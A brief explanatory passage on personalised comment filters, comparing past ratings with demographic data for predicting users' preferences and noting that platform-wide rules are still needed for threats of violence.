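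For a personal filter, a person's past ratings usually predict their judgements better than demographic attributes do, and using them doesn't require anyone to disclose their race or religion. New users have no past ratings, but they could rate a few example comments at sign-up. *Beyond Consensus* cites research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, which limits how accurate any personal model can be.

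If users adjust a filter themselves, the platform doesn't have to guess their preferences from their age or gender. One person can hide all profanity while another hides only threats. But a filter controls only what the person using it sees. Someone who hides a post calling for violence against them is still in danger if other people read it. Platforms therefore need a common rule for removing such posts, and have to decide whose judgement that rule should follow.
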